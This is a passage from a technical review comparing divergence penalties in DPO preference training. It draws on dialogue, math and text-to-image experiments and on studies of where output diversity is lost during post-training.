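| Slocum and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Anthropic HH | Seven alphas, from reverse to forward KL | One | None reported | GPT-4o-mini; reward model |
| *The Choice of Divergence* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OmniSQL-32B | SQL and mathematics | Both KLs, Jensen–Shannon, three alphas | Several for reverse KL, three for Jensen–Shannon | Best of three | Program that checks answers |

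Anthropic HH is the only dialogue dataset in the f-DPO rows, and *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* used it too, again with Pythia 2.8B. None of the f-DPO experiments measured diversity at more than one penalty strength. Repeated runs are also rare. Kim and colleagues plot standard deviations for some win rates, but they don't state in the accompanying text whether these come from retraining the model or only from repeating the sampling and judging.

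The Mistral and Pythia experiments differ in training setup as well as model size. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained for 5,000 steps with eight pairs per step, or 40,000 pairs, about a quarter as many as in the Pythia repetition. They also started from a general-purpose instruction model, whereas Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred HH responses. Any of these choices could explain a difference between the two sets of results.

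Kim and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but only to test their own loss. They probably had enough compute to include f-DPO in those runs, since they report that every experiment finished in under ten hours on four GPUs. Many university groups could therefore test f-DPO at several penalty strengths on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### What the choice of data does

Slocum and colleagues note that much of the 37% disagreement between raters in Anthropic HH is thought to be random error. If every pair is equally contested, a 37% disagreement rate means that about 75% of people prefer the more popular response in each pair.

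This disagreement between raters limits any model's measured accuracy. A model that always picked the more popular response would match a single rater's label about 75% of the time, or 63% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Reverse KL's 67% accuracy in the original experiment is between these figures, so it may be close to the highest accuracy possible with these labels.

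Whether extra variety is desirable also depends on why people disagree. If people split 75–25 on a pair of responses and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 writes the less popular response about once in 59,000 tries under reverse KL and once in 23 under forward KL. If the 25% made mistakes, reverse KL works like a majority vote and removes the errors, as Slocum and colleagues point out. If they had different tastes, it removes an answer that a quarter of people wanted. The dataset records one choice per pair, which isn't enough to distinguish mistakes from differences in taste.

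Replies labeled as preferred can also contain errors. In one HH conversation that Kim and colleagues reprint, a user asks for music recommendations, and the preferred reply says that the Strokes appeared in the mid-1990s, although the band formed in 1998.

That reply is 45 words long, which is short for a current chatbot. Length matters because the penalty applies to the whole response. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the rejected response had to become 11 times less likely under forward KL and 22,000 times less likely under reverse KL. Spread over 50 tokens, that is a drop of about 5% per token under forward KL and 18% under reverse KL. Over 500 tokens, the drops are only 0.5% and 2%. A forward KL model trained on long answers at the same β might therefore hardly change, so the HH results may not carry over to essays or reports.

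Anthropic's assistants, not the models being trained, wrote the responses in the training data. The f-DPO loss uses only the two responses in each pair, while the diversity scores use new responses that the trained model writes. So the penalty can affect measured diversity only through how training on the assistants' responses generalises to the model's own. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, as in the Pythia experiments, narrows the gap between the two. Mistral-7B-Instruct had its own style, and the HH responses may have been quite unlike anything it would write.

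### The text-to-image study

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied f-DPO to Stable Diffusion v1-5 in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many steps. The loss is the same as for text, except that u compares the probability of the whole sequence of steps. They combined f-DPO with Step-aware Preference Optimization (SPO), an existing method in which a preference model evaluates partly finished images at each step.

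The experiment tested seven penalties on 400 prompts from the HPS-V2 benchmark. In the table of quality scores, the first two columns measure how well the image matches the prompt, and the other four predict how much people would like it. Higher scores are better in all six columns.

| Model | CLIPScore | VQAScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.352 | 0.601 | 5.648 | 0.173 | 20.908 | 26.933 |
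| Reverse KL | 0.363 | 0.654 | 5.812 | 0.619 | 21.621 | 27.801 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.641 | 5.827 | 0.561 | 21.528 | 27.848 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.361 | 0.651 | 5.755 | 0.622 | 21.569 | 27.762 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.358 | 0.630 | 5.769 | 0.491 | 21.357 | 27.712 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.361 | 0.633 | 5.821 | 0.561 | 21.483 | 27.675 |
| Forward KL | 0.362 | 0.646 | 5.844 | 0.551 | 21.552 | 27.822 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.361 | 0.647 | 5.884 | 0.631 | 21.635 | 27.850 |

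For diversity, they compared pairs of images by their embeddings (CLIP similarity), learned visual features (LPIPS), pixels (RMSE) and structure (SSIM and FSIM). They also measured entropy, which captures the amount of detail within a single image, not the difference between images. Another score, PSNR, is RMSE on a logarithmic scale and is left out below. Arrows show whether a higher or lower score means more variety.

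| Model | CLIP similarity ↓ | LPIPS ↑ | RMSE ↑ | SSIM ↓ | FSIM ↓ | Entropy 1D ↑ | Entropy 2D ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.799 | 0.631 | 0.0202 | 0.734 | 0.294 | 7.255 | 14.062 |
| Reverse KL | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.0234 | 0.666 | 0.309 | 7.538 | 14.452 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.843 | 0.631 | 0.0249 | 0.643 | 0.303 | 7.488 | 14.362 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.839 | 0.621 | 0.0234 | 0.673 | 0.312 | 7.583 | 14.410 |
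| α = 0.6 | 0.839 | 0.639 | 0.0253 | 0.632 | 0.306 | 7.455 | 14.365 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.0236 | 0.669 | 0.307 | 7.539 | 14.301 |
| Forward KL | 0.844 | 0.620 | 0.0240 | 0.657 | 0.305 | 7.508 | 14.342 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.847 | 0.620 | 0.0242 | 0.651 | 0.310 | 7.538 | 14.580 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that Jensen–Shannon gives the best trade-off. It scores highest on all four measures of human preference and beats or matches reverse KL on most diversity measures.

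Jensen–Shannon's lead over reverse KL is small, at about two standard errors on aesthetics and half a standard error or less on the other three preference scores. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more precise, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations. Jensen–Shannon's images are the least varied of the seven models' on CLIP similarity, which comes closest to measuring whether two images show the same thing. Training reduced variety on this measure under every penalty. Switching from reverse KL to the best alternative on this measure, α = 0.6, would have avoided about a sixth of the loss, but that model was the worst or second worst of the seven on all six quality scores.

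Variety, as measured by LPIPS, goes up and down as α increases, whereas under the mass-covering account it should rise steadily from reverse KL to forward KL. The fluctuation looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty.

The penalty strength may explain the rest. Sun and colleagues drew their loss surfaces with β = 10 but don't give the value they used in training. If it was also 10, the rejected image has to become only 9.5% rarer under reverse KL, 9.1% under forward KL and 17% under Jensen–Shannon to produce a reward margin of 1. At that strength the two KL penalties are nearly the same, and Jensen–Shannon is roughly reverse KL at half the strength. Jensen–Shannon gave slightly higher preference scores and less variety in what the images show, as would be expected from a weaker penalty.

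Their own explanation is based on gradients. They show that forward KL lowers the rejected image's probability the most relative to how much it raises the preferred image's, reverse KL the least, and Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences fall in between. The argument is sound, and it also applies to text because it uses only the formula for f. But it describes the direction of each training step, not the optimal policy, where Jensen–Shannon doesn't fall between the two KLs.

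The image results are therefore only loosely relevant to text. Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL behave alike in both the image and dialogue experiments. But we can't tell from the image results whether Jensen–Shannon is better for a chatbot, because pixel and texture scores have no counterpart in text and SPO gets its preferences from a model instead of a fixed set of human choices.

Two other image papers are easy to misread as evidence on the same question. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) favours reverse KL as the measure of distance from the policy to the optimal policy, and leaves the penalty unchanged. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) compares forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon as penalties toward a reference model, but it uses reinforcement learning rather than f-DPO.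 Its models build an image one token at a time, which makes them closer to language models than Stable Diffusion is.

### Variety lost before preference training

All of these experiments measure how much variety preference training removes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at every stage of post-training. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from each stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 models with 7 billion parameters each.

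Two of its lineages, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, uses only reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in embedding diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
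| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning and little in DPO, while Instruct lost a large part in DPO. Both are branches of one model family, so the result doesn't show how other families behave. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data. Think learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, and Instruct from a broader mix of sources. But the data isn't the only difference, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model. Instruct's fine-tuning recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost.

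Some of the lost diversity is harmless because some of the base model's varied outputs are wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

A penalty toward a reference model can't restore diversity that the reference model has already lost. At its strongest, the penalty returns the reference model itself. At weaker settings, equally good answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so an answer that has become rare there stays rare. Training can make it common again only if the reward favours it.

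A penalty that prevented all loss of variety during DPO would have left Olmo Think with 38% of the base model's variety after that stage instead of 34%, and Olmo Instruct with 62% instead of 39%. Nobody measured the base model in the Pythia experiments, so we don't know how much variety the SFT model had already lost.

Measured changes in diversity also depend on the score used. On creative writing, Think's embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while a length-adjusted version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80, meaning that its stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. The original f-DPO experiments used word-based scores and entropy, which could have missed this kind of change.

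Better fine-tuning data may improve the reference model more than any later penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three social surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question matched. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents' answers did. With enough data, all four models came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' answers were more varied than people's before fine-tuning and became less varied after it.

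Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's repetition rate and the target distribution's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, which supervised fine-tuning reduces. A model that fits its data well must therefore be about as varied as the data. A model that fits narrow data well would therefore also be narrow, which is consistent with what happened to Think.

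### Libraries, released models and larger tests

Trying another divergence only requires replacing log u with f′(u) in the loss. Wang and colleagues released their code, and Hugging Face's TRL library has offered Jensen–Shannon and alpha-divergences as settings in its DPO trainer, with reverse KL as the default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends starting with reverse KL and switching only if the model is too conservative. Its alpha scale runs in the opposite direction from Wang and colleagues', so combining its advice with their formula requires checking which end of the scale corresponds to reverse KL.

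Some training stages have no divergence penalty to replace. In one documented case, the developers of Olmo 3, a released model, used DPO and then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Some preference methods also have no penalty to replace because they drop the reference model. One of them, SimPO, scores responses by their average log-probability per token. In benchmark results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Kim and colleagues report, SimPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 53.7%, against 48.2% for DPO.

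The evidence on models above 8 billion parameters comes from reinforcement learning. *The Choice of Divergence* trained the 32-billion-parameter OmniSQL, but it used database queries and included no reverse KL run.
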